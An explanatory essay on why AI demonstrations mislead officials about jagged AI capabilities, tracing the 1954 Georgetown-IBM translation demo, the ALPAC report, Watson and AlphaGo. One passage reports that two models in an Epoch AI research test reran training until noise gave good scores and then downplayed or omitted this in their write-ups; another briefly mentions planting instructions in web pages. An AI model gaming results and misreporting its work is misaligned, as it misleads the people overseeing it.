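# How AI demonstrations mislead policymakers about uneven capabilities

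## Uneven AI skills and what a demonstration can show

In a demonstration of artificial intelligence (AI), a presenter shows an audience a system performing a task the presenter has chosen, either live or in a recording. Researchers and companies have given demonstrations to officials, legislators and the press since the 1950s, and some of the people who fund, buy or regulate AI have based their idea of it on what they saw. Demonstrations are a poor guide because AI systems have uneven capabilities, often called jagged, which means that a system does some tasks very well and fails at others that people find equally hard or easier. People who see a system do something difficult can therefore infer much less about its other abilities than they could if a person had done it. They may overestimate the system or, if it fails on stage, underestimate it.

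In the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, compared how the best models of 2024 did on two kinds of task. They got about half the questions right on GPQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of doctoral-level questions that a web search does not answer, but they struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, describes the same pattern in systems that answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

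### Where the "jagged frontier" comes from

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic consulting work to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One set of 18 tasks involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Compared with the group without AI, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their output more than 40% higher.

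The researchers chose another task because they expected the model to fail at it. The consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet and a set of interview notes. The notes contained details that reversed the conclusion the figures seemed to support. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

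The "frontier" is the boundary between what the AI can and cannot do. Among tasks that look equally hard to a person, some fall far inside it and others outside. The consultants were skilled and used the tool themselves, yet many still followed its wrong answers on a task outside the frontier. Later experiments have measured how people generalise from an AI's answers. The study's percentages are out of date. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026), almost no rigorous field evidence existed when the working paper came out in September 2023, and *Organization Science* formally published the study only in March 2026, several generations of models later. The study also tested only one task outside the frontier, so it shows that people can do worse when they do not realise a task is beyond the AI, but gives little evidence of how often they encounter such tasks.

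### The same pattern in late 2026

AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including some that had been open for decades. Anyone who judges models as they would judge people would expect them to do respectable machine-learning research too. The research group Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and asked it to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The existing technique came from a recent paper by human researchers, and in it an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or had access to the internet.

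GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when results were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous reading, which doesn't account for its technique slowing training down, would give it 35%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol's left it out, so both made the work look better than it was. Newer models scored higher but still did not match the human method, even though their training data probably included the human paper.

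This is one task, and Epoch calls the results early. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation group METR, found that the skills that matter for AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. The Epoch result therefore doesn't show that progress has stalled. It does show that in the same year, models from the same few companies could achieve historic results in one intellectual field and mediocre results in another that looks no harder to most people.

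### Why the skills are uneven

Toner lists four causes of this unevenness. The most important in recent years is how easily someone can check an answer. Developers now improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded for success. Where a computer can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming, this training can continue almost without limit. Nobody has a comparable signal for business strategy, which may take years to prove right or wrong, or for scheduling three children's summer camps around their friends, their ages and the camps' dates.

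AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the same point to tests of AI research, arguing that agents make progress where success is easy to verify and that such tests cover only narrow tasks. But ease of checking cannot fully explain where agents succeed. The agents in the Epoch test had a score to aim at, but each measurement required an expensive training run and included random noise, whereas a computer can check a formal proof cheaply and conclusively.

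Another factor is context, which is everything a person needs to know about a situation to act well in it. Toner contrasts a programmer, who can paste a body of code into a model, with a colleague who manages grant money at Georgetown. The colleague's job involves using several clumsy web portals, working from guidance documents that are sometimes out of date, and knowing whom to call when an exception is needed. The job is not among the most intellectually demanding, but almost none of the context it requires exists as text that someone could give to a model.

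Hostile settings also make AI skills uneven. A scientist working with a model wants it to succeed, while a model that deals with the public or a military opponent encounters people who want it to fail. They can, for instance, plant instructions in a web page that the model will read. Toner's last cause is physical work, which is harder to separate from cognitive work than the usual talk of "cognitive tasks" suggests. An experienced chemist can advise a younger one over a video call, which makes the advice a remote task by definition, but the advice draws on decades of tinkering with apparatus.

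It is less clear why a machine's skill profile should differ from a human one. The standard explanation is that evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to their ancestors, while AI has different hardware and learning biases. Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that this explanation has difficulty accounting for how AI has steadily matched or passed people at recognising faces and producing language, which are exactly the sort of skills evolution rewarded.

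### Whether it will last

Many people expect the unevenness to pass. Toner reports one version of this view, that AI systems able to automate AI research will use that ability to fix their own weaknesses. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant experiment, discusses another in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. The writer Tomas Pueyo holds that AI ability is growing so fast, while human ability stays nearly fixed, that even AI's weakest skills will eventually surpass human ability. An AI might then still be relatively bad at running a vending machine but run one better than any person. Coey argues that if cautious observers wait until a jagged system's worst skill reaches the human level, its other skills will by then be far beyond it.

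Mollick replies that some of AI's weak skills may not improve. Models do not permanently learn from new tasks, and this may be harder to fix than developers hope. Small gaps can also hold up large jobs. In one study, GPT-4.1, with careful prompting and support, took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence. The researchers estimated that this was about twelve years of human work. But the model could not contact researchers to ask for unpublished data. This accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but it meant the process still needed a human expert. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but asks in what order the skills will arrive and how far apart.

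So far the record fits Mollick's description better. Individual gaps close, sometimes within months, but others remain, and people find more as they try the systems on new work. Coey thinks the difference between the best and worst performance is still growing. Automated research could still change this by repairing the gaps, but that depends on an ability that Epoch's two models did not have.

### Four inferences from a demonstration

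Someone who sees an AI system succeed in a demonstration may infer that it would succeed again, that it can do similar tasks, that it would perform as well in other settings, or that its successor will do even better. Someone who sees it fail may infer the opposite on each point. These inferences can be right, but the demonstration alone is not enough to support them.

Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 20% of the time. A presenter who records ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a film of that success will look just like one of a system that never fails. The reruns in the Epoch test were a case of this kind of selection. Even a single attempt, honestly reported, is weak evidence of reliability. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, one success rules out only success rates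 below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%. Long jobs are less reliable because every step has to work. Coey multiplies the steps' chances of success, so a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a job of twenty independent steps on only about 36% of attempts.

Reliability hardly matters for some tasks. A correct proof, for example, is correct however many failed attempts came before it. Coey advises looking at the best performance when one success is enough, and at the worst when one failure could be a catastrophe. A viewer therefore has to know which kind of task the demonstration represents.

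Intuitions about people do the most harm when observers use them to judge from one task how an AI system will do on others. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who formerly led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this error in a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI. When a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, the listener rightly assumes that the person also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether one can eat it. A program that produces the same caption may be unable to answer either question. Brooks wrote that people confuse performance with competence when they see a machine do a task and assume it has the general ability of a person who can do the same task.

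In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the same argument about language models, with evidence that a model can do well on one task and badly on a nearly identical one. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and this weakness may since have been fixed, but the results still show that success on one task does not guarantee success on a similar one.

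A model's failure at one task is also a poor guide to how well it does others. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, and the model passed up the sale. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. A visitor who saw only these mistakes would have had no reason to guess that models of that generation were already very useful to programmers.

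An AI system that succeeds in a demonstration may fail elsewhere, and Toner's causes help explain why. A presenter can pick a task with a clear right answer, supply all the context beforehand and keep hostile users out. The system may also rely on something that happens to be present in the test. Mitchell cites a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because doctors tend to lay a ruler beside the malignant ones. Broad test scores do not remove the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its general capability index.

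But a demonstration can also make a system look worse than it is. A model's performance depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and retries used to get the best out of it. The Cochrane result needed a lot of elicitation, and a model answering a single improvised question in a committee room gets almost none.

Long before language models, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s on, warned against judging the next AI system by the current one. He argued that AI researchers kept mistaking a first step for progress along a continuum from their early successes to human-level intelligence. By that reasoning, he remarked, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew such a continuum in a chart that Toner criticises. He labelled successive models as a preschooler,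 an elementary-school pupil and a smart high-school student, and extended the line to an automated AI researcher.

Dreyfus's point is about what an early success proves, and it doesn't justify concluding from an early failure that later success is impossible. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, the best agent when the benchmark was released completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a paying client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5 with better supporting software. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty.

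Mollick explains such jumps with the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient", meaning the one lagging part that holds back a whole system. Models had been able to summarise a book for a slide presentation for over a year, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released a much better image generator, and its software could draw each slide as a picture. Anyone judging the earlier slides would have thought the models were bad at making presentations, when they already had most of the skill and lacked only the ability to draw the slides.

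## The 1954 machine translation demonstration and the 1966 report that ended its funding

Machine translation was misjudged in both ways within thirteen years. In January 1954 a computer in New York translated about sixty Russian sentences into readable English, and newspapers predicted general translation within a few years. In November 1966 a committee advising the United States government reported that no useful machine translation was in prospect, and the government largely stopped funding research on it for about two decades.

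### The demonstration in New York

The demonstration took place on 7 January 1954 at the headquarters of International Business Machines (IBM) on Madison Avenue. IBM provided its 701 computer and a programmer, the mathematician Peter Sheridan, while Georgetown University in Washington provided the linguistics. According to Ornstein (1955), in *Mechanical Translation*, the invited audience consisted of government officials, linguists and scientists. Reporters also attended. A typist who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto a card in Roman letters, and a printer produced the English six or seven seconds later.

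Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." Fewer dealt with politics, law or military affairs, but journalists preferred to quote these, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, organised the demonstration. He had been Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. In 1952 he was invited to speak at the first conference on machine translation and wrote a talk full of doubts, but on the way there he began to question them and destroyed the script. He came home convinced that the field needed a working example more than further theory, and IBM's chairman, Thomas J. Watson, an old friend, agreed to help. Dostert chose Russian because few Americans could read it and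 untranslated Soviet publications were piling up. *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, John Hutchins's history of the event and the fullest available, suggests that he had another and probably more important aim of attracting money for research at Georgetown.

### One sentence, step by step

The system had a dictionary of 250 entries and six rules, devised by Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist. Some entries were whole Russian words, and others were stems or endings. Each had one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code told the program which rule to apply, and the rule then searched for the other codes on neighbouring entries. Four of the rules are enough to translate the sentence that newspapers quoted most often:

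- An entry with no first code gives its first English equivalent, in the original order.
- Code 121 sends the program to the next entry. If that entry has code 221, the program prints the first equivalent, and if it has 222, the second.
- Code 131 sends it back to look for code 23 on the entries just before. If it finds one, it prints the second equivalent, which is usually a blank. If not, it prints the first equivalent and moves it in front of the preceding word.
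- Code 151 sends it forward to look for code 25. If it finds one, it prints the second equivalent, and if not, the first.

The other two rules swapped neighbouring words or chose an equivalent based on the preceding word. The Russian sentence was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*.

| Entry | English equivalents | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
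| vyelyichyina | magnitude | No first code | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | 121: finds 222 on the next entry | angle |
| -a | of / blank | 131: finds no 23 | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | No first code | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | 151: finds 25 on the ending of *dlyini* | the relation |
| -yem | by / blank | 131: finds no 23 | by the relation |
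| dlyin- and -i | length; of / blank | 131 on the ending: finds no 23 | of length |
| dug- and -yi | arc; of / blank | 131 on the ending: finds no 23 | of arc |
| k | to / for | 121: finds 221 on the next entry | to |
| radyius- | radius | No first code | radius |
| -u | to / blank | 131: finds 23 on *k* | blank |

The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." Without the code 23 on *k*, it would have printed "to to radius".

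This process requires no knowledge of Russian, or even of what a noun is. Before Sheridan wrote the program, the linguists gave the sentences and instructions to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials also produced the right translations.

Some codes captured a real regularity. The Russian words for "angle" and "coal" share a stem but take different endings, so the ending can distinguish them. Other codes only produced the right translations for the chosen sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya*, for example, was translated as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code on the preceding word. Garvin gave the name Vladimir the code for "appears", because one sentence was "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning." He gave "understanding" the code for "constitutes", because another began "International understanding constitutes an important factor". The translation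 of a Russian sentence meaning "Vladimir is an important factor" would therefore have begun "Vladimir appears", although every word in it was in the dictionary. Hutchins calls it "a bit of trickery" that, in a sentence about "the science of oxygen compounds", the deciding code was on "compounds", the word next to the verb, although the subject was "science".

The system translated all sixty sentences correctly, but the linguists had written the sentences first and fitted the dictionary to them, so it was bound to succeed on them whether or not the method worked on anything else. If someone had drawn sixty sentences at random from Russian chemistry journals, the same result would have ruled out a success rate below about 95%, at the usual standard of confidence. Most unseen sentences would have contained words missing from the dictionary. The sample also had no questions, negatives or subordinate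 clauses. The chemistry rules could have handled more sentences of the form "X is produced from Y" once someone added the words, but such sentences are only a small part of what chemists write.

### What the organisers and newspapers predicted

The organisers disclosed in IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), that the linguists had first written out Russian sentences and then worked out where to put the codes to get the right English. Robert Plumb instead wrote in his front-page *New York Times* story that the scholars had first assembled a vocabulary covering seven broad fields and then determined the rules of syntax (reprinted in full in Hutchins, *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, 1994). Readers of his version could easily take the sentences for samples of what the machine could do in those fields.

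Reporters mentioned the 250 words and six rules, so their readers knew that the system was small, but readers could not judge how hard it would be to enlarge. Dostert estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Plumb compared the computer's memory, which could hold roughly a million five-letter words, with the 600,000 entries in the largest Webster's dictionary, as though storage were the main obstacle. The press release included a warning that even this small piece of two languages had needed two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but very few reporters mentioned it.

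Dostert forecast that machine translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three years". Cuthbert Hurd, who led IBM's side of the project, expected a purpose-built translating computer in three to five years. Ubell's *It's all done by machine* (1954), on the front page of the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported the scientists' hope that such machines would translate freely within a few years. *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954), in *Chemical and Engineering News*, said the translator might revolutionise communication between cultures.

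Dostert cautioned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. A *Christian Science Monitor* editorial pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words. In 1955 Ornstein warned readers of *Science* that the publicity had made the problem look largely solved.

Dostert tried to be modest by calling the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight. The comparison implied that the machine was primitive but that better ones would develop from it, which did not happen. When Georgetown began a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. Of the four inferences a viewer can draw from a demonstration, the one about the system's successors misled people most in this case.

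### Where the money came from

Georgetown did not receive its first government grant until 29 June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The $100,000 came through the National Science Foundation, with $65,000 of it from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). By March 1963 the project had received about $1.7 million, most of it directly from the CIA, whose director, Allen Dulles, was a good friend of Dostert's.

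Given the Cold War, the government would probably have spent some of this money even without the demonstration, because the military wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing. At the 1952 conference, before Dostert had built anything, a Defense Department representative said that his department and probably other agencies would fund projects. Government accounts list Navy spending on machine translation from 1953.

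The demonstration may still have influenced the 1956 grant indirectly, through the Soviet interest in machine translation that it helped encourage. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, writes that the grant seemed at the time to be a response to that interest. Dimitrij Panov, who later led a Soviet translation project, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the system at work, and Soviet journals described it the following year. But the Soviet researchers also had reasons of their own, since the state had lifted its restrictions on this kind of computing after Stalin's death in 1953.

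The demonstration's effect on expectations is easier to show than its effect on funding. It introduced most of the public to the idea of machine translation and surprised other researchers, many of whom had not known that Georgetown was working on the problem. Several disliked the publicity and thought it premature, though it also encouraged new groups to start work. Hutchins believes that the demonstration led agencies to accept optimistic forecasts too uncritically and to fund research too freely. This is plausible, but general demand for Russian translation explains the timing of the funding at least as well. The demonstration probably had more effect on how much the agencies expected, and how soon, than on whether they funded the research at all.

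### What the ALPAC committee found

By 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. It began work in April 1964, heard from translators, users and researchers, and commissioned tests. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) covers human translation as much as computers because the committee wanted to know whether the government needed machine translation at all.

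The committee concluded that there was no such need. In a sample from *Physics Abstracts*, 76% of the papers were already in English, and a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. Translators were plentiful. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office, had 4,000 freelance translators under contract and gave work to about 300 of them in an average month. The committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to spend large sums on mechanising a small and poorly paid trade.

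To illustrate translation quality, the 1966 report printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Air Force's system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A system developed from Georgetown's later work translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". In a separate study, people who read the Air Force system's unedited translations of physics texts were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When an editor corrected the output first, these gaps shrank to 3%, 11% and 13%, respectively.

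Correcting the translations also removed the expected savings. The Air Force's edited machine translation cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words before overheads, while outside contractors charged $33 including overheads. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its translations better. It also promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's machine translations took 109 days on average, largely because of editing, production and queues between the stages.

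The committee then set eleven sentences from the Georgetown-IBM system beside these recent samples and remarked that the older ones were more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw because the older system was built for a handful of sentences, while the newer ones worked on text that nobody had prepared for them. The criticism is fair, though the committee does not seem to have been fooled. It described the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected" and added in a footnote that good results on such text had no practical significance. Even so, the comparison it invited made twelve years of work look like a decline, when the task had become much harder.

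### Did ALPAC judge the field too narrowly?

Many critics have objected that the committee judged a whole field by its immediate usefulness. The committee had named two good reasons for an agency to fund this research: the work was intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's mission, or it clearly promised early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. It decided that most of the money had been spent for the second reason and judged the results accordingly. This was a reasonable test, since the agencies had hoped for working translation systems.

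The committee still recommended supporting linguistics as a science, without regard to any foreseeable use in translation, and Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. He wanted that research done on a fairly large scale because "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive. The 1954 demonstration fits that description.

The committee's measure of usefulness is more open to criticism. It considered the translations that American officials and scientists needed, mainly from Russian, and ignored commerce, industry and translation between other languages. It also measured need by demand at existing prices and speeds. When it learned that demand for one subsidised programme's translations was five times what the programme could supply, it answered that people will always want more of almost anything free. But a successful machine would have made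 translation very cheap, so this demand was evidence of what such a machine might be worth.

Some people were already using the poor translations. The journalist Bryce Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's findings for *Science*, spoke to an official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For two years, 16 to 20 scientists there had regularly used unedited machine translation. They were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". It was no cheaper there than human translation, but it arrived much sooner. This is one official's account of a small group, but it shows that a translation can be bad by a translator's standards and still be useful to a specialist who needs it quickly. Georgetown's project director, R. Ross Macdonald, complained that the committee had not studied such users thoroughly enough. He also wrongly predicted freely usable machine translation within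 four to five years, much as Dostert had in 1954.

### The collapse of funding and the return of machine translation

Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and led the public and other scientists to believe that machine translation was hopeless. Researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in it. But the committee itself thought a sudden success was very unlikely, not impossible, and it quoted Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. Many people took the committee's judgement of the systems of 1965 to apply to anything computers could ever do.

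The report deepened and prolonged a decline in funding that disappointing results had already started. Nelson wrote that agencies had been losing confidence and cutting funds for four or five years. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, although it rose sharply for one year in 1964. Georgetown's funding stopped in 1963. A few projects outlived the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC put government spending over the decade at about $20 million, but Hutchins thinks $12 to $13 million is more accurate for machine translation research in the United States, because the larger figure includes conferences, foreign and unrelated research, and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

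Research continued in Europe and Japan, and American government support began to return in the early 1990s. Around 2012, the trade publication CIO noted that anyone with a smartphone could type the 1954 sentences into Google Translate and get an English translation in about ten seconds. The phone could also translate sentences that nobody had prepared for it, which the 701 could not.

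## Watson and AlphaGo: game victories read as general ability

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on clues its makers had never seen. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. These were real contests, unlike the 1954 translation demonstration, for which the linguists wrote the sentences that their machine translated. But legislators, hospitals and governments then drew doubtful conclusions from the victories about work that has little in common with a quiz or a board game.

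### What Jeopardy! required

A *Jeopardy!* contestant reads a clue, tries to buzz in first and gives a short answer phrased as a question. A right answer earns the value of the clue and a wrong one loses it, so a good player also has to judge when not to buzz. Ferrucci and colleagues, the IBM team that built Watson, studied past games and reported in *Building Watson* (2010) that winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right.

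Watson had about three seconds for each clue. It first analysed the wording to work out what kind of thing the answer was, such as a city or a book. Then it searched a stored library of encyclopedias, news and other texts for possible answers, often collecting hundreds. More than a hundred scoring methods checked each candidate, for instance by comparing dates or measuring how closely a passage that mentioned it matched the clue. A statistical model trained on thousands of old clues combined these scores into a confidence figure for each candidate, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if the highest figure was high enough. The task was easier because nearly all the answers were well-known names and things. IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers in a large sample were titles of Wikipedia articles.

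Watson finished the televised match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Some of that margin came from the buzzer, which Watson pressed faster and more consistently than a person can. In the category "U.S. Cities", Watson answered Toronto to a clue describing Chicago's two airports. Its confidence score for that answer was low, and it had wagered only $947.

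### Five members of Congress play Watson

On 28 February, less than two weeks after the last broadcast, IBM brought Watson to a Washington hotel to play five members of the House of Representatives. Only IBM employees and congressional staff could attend, according to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Falls to N.J. Congressman Rush Holt in Mock 'Jeopardy' Round* (2011). Two members faced Watson in each of three rounds. Subtracting the scores of the first two rounds from the evening's totals, 40,300 for Watson and 30,000 for the members, gives the third-round scores.

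| Round | Watson | Members |
|---|---|---|
| First | $6,200 | Rush Holt $8,600, Bill Cassidy $1,000 |
| Second | $22,500 | Jim Himes $7,600, Jared Polis $6,800 |
| Third | $11,600 | Jim Himes and Nan Hayworth, $6,000 together |

Watson won two rounds and the contest overall, but the headlines were about the round it lost. Holt, the congressman who won that round, was an unusual opponent, a nuclear physicist who had won five games of *Jeopardy!* decades earlier, as PBS NewsHour's *Congressman vs. the Machine* (2011) pointed out. Watson may also have played worse than it did on television, since The Week's *The genius congressman who beat Watson at 'Jeopardy!'* described it as a "slightly slower" version. Anyone who knew only that a congressman had beaten Watson would have underrated it, even as a quiz player.

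Those who played Watson were more inclined to think its skill would carry over to other jobs. Holt thought the technology could be extremely useful in medical diagnosis and air traffic control. But he told Roll Call's *HOH's One-Minute Recess*, "I doubt if a computer will be replacing a Congressional staffer anytime soon." Polis, who had lost by $15,700, joked that he hoped Watson would not run against him. IBM said it wanted a conversation about how technology could help society. At a trade fair in Germany at about the same time, IBM's chief executive, Sam Palmisano, talked about using Watson in finance and health care, and the audience then watched it answer health questions.

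Nobody at the hotel had seen Watson diagnose a patient or direct an aircraft. Holt's idea was reasonable as a research proposal, because doctors have to find relevant facts in a large literature, but it needed testing in hospitals. Several hospitals paid to try it.

### Watson in cancer care

In 2012 the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York agreed to help train Watson in oncology. In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that Watson would power its "Moon Shots" mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. MD Anderson's system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to combine patients' records with the medical literature and recommend treatments.

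Auditors from the University of Texas System, to which MD Anderson belongs, reviewed the project in November 2016. The centre had paid about $39 million to IBM and about $23 million to the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers. IBM's contract had started at $2.4 million and was extended twelve times. Doctors had tried the system in pilots but were not using it to treat patients. The system did not work with the centre's new electronic records, its information on drugs and trials was out of date, and IBM had stopped supporting it that September. The auditors stressed that they had examined how MD Anderson bought the system and offered no opinion on its science. Their review is good evidence that the project failed, but only weak evidence about whether Watson gave bad advice.

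Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT examined the advice given by Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering and sold to hospitals in several countries. They reported in September 2017 that it still had trouble learning the differences between forms of cancer. Its recommendations reflected the preferences of the small group of New York doctors who had trained it, and doctors abroad complained that the advice did not suit their patients. IBM had published no independent study showing that patients did better with it.

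In July 2018 the same reporters described internal IBM presentations about "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations that customers and specialists had found. IBM had trained the product largely on invented patients, including 635 with lung cancer and only 106 with ovarian cancer. In one example, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding. That patient was also invented, and STAT found no evidence that the product had harmed any real patients.

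Hospitals mostly measured how often Watson agreed with their own doctors, and the results varied widely. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), some of whom worked for IBM, compared Watson's advice on 638 breast cancers with the decisions of a panel of specialists in Bengaluru, India, and reported 93% agreement. They counted a match whenever the panel's choice was among the treatments Watson either recommended or listed for consideration. Agreement was 73% before the panel reviewed the cases where it had first disagreed, which it did because some treatments had changed since the original decisions. At a South Korean hospital, Won-Suk Lee and colleagues (2018) found that Watson's recommended treatments matched the doctors' choice in about 49% of 656 colon cancer cases, or about 66% when they also counted the options it listed for consideration. STAT reported that a Danish hospital dropped the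 product after finding about 33% agreement.

Even the highest of these figures would not show that Watson was a good oncologist. A system that lists several acceptable treatments will often include the one the doctors chose, and most patients with a common cancer get a standard treatment that a doctor could look up. A hospital would pay for help with the difficult cases, where improving the patient's outcome matters more than agreeing with the doctors.

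Watson's quiz skill did not carry over to cancer care, which lacked almost everything that had made *Jeopardy!* manageable. A clue has one short answer that somebody has usually written down, and IBM had thousands of old clues with their answers. A cancer patient's record mixes abbreviations, scans and notes by different people. The best treatment may be unknown, and the results of a treatment may take years to appear. Watson could stay silent on half the clues and still win, but a patient needs a decision. The Watson name also misled buyers. Watson for Oncology learned from cases that doctors had prepared for it, so much of what it did was new and had not been tested on *Jeopardy!* IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell much of its health-data business to an investment firm.

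### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory and each other's stones. The first move can go on any of the 361 points, and the second on any of the remaining 360. *알파고의 구성* (김, 2016), a set of slides from a South Korean software-policy institute, puts the number of possible games at about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, far too many for any computer to check. Positions are also hard to judge because one bad move can lose the game while leaving the board almost unchanged, as the machine-learning researcher Yu Kai explained in 科技导报's *余凯：具有决策能力的人工智能将改变世界* (2016).

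DeepMind dealt with these problems by training two neural networks, which are programs that adjust themselves to fit examples. The policy network suggested moves worth considering. It learned first from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. The value network estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position, and learned from games AlphaGo played against itself.

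A search then put the two together. Starting from the current position, AlphaGo explored possible continuations thousands of times, and at each step it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of the explorations that have gone through the move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the balance between the two terms. DeepMind's full version of the second term also accounts for how often the search has visited the position. At first N is small, so the search mostly follows the policy network's suggestions. As N grows, the second term shrinks and Q counts for more. To judge a new position, AlphaGo gave half the weight to the value network and half to the result of one fast game played to the end. Once the search had reached a position more than 40 times, it began to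 explore the moves beyond it. When time was up, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most.

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules never change and both players see the whole board, so a simulated game is exactly like a real one. AlphaGo could easily play itself millions of times, and the score showed who won each game. Toner ranks ease of checking first among the recent causes of uneven AI skills, and a game of Go is about as easy to check as anything. Few problems in business or government have even one of these features.

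On 10 March 2016, the day after the first game, Science and Technology Daily (2016) quoted Lin Huimin, the director of a Chinese state laboratory for computer science. Lin argued that computers will always win at board games eventually, because even complex ones have fixed rules and limited variation, and that the media should not report one game as computers defeating humanity.

### Blind spots inside the game

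AlphaGo's ability was uneven even at Go. Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo responded to his 78th move with a series of poor moves. DeepMind's team said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing Lee's move at about one in 10,000.

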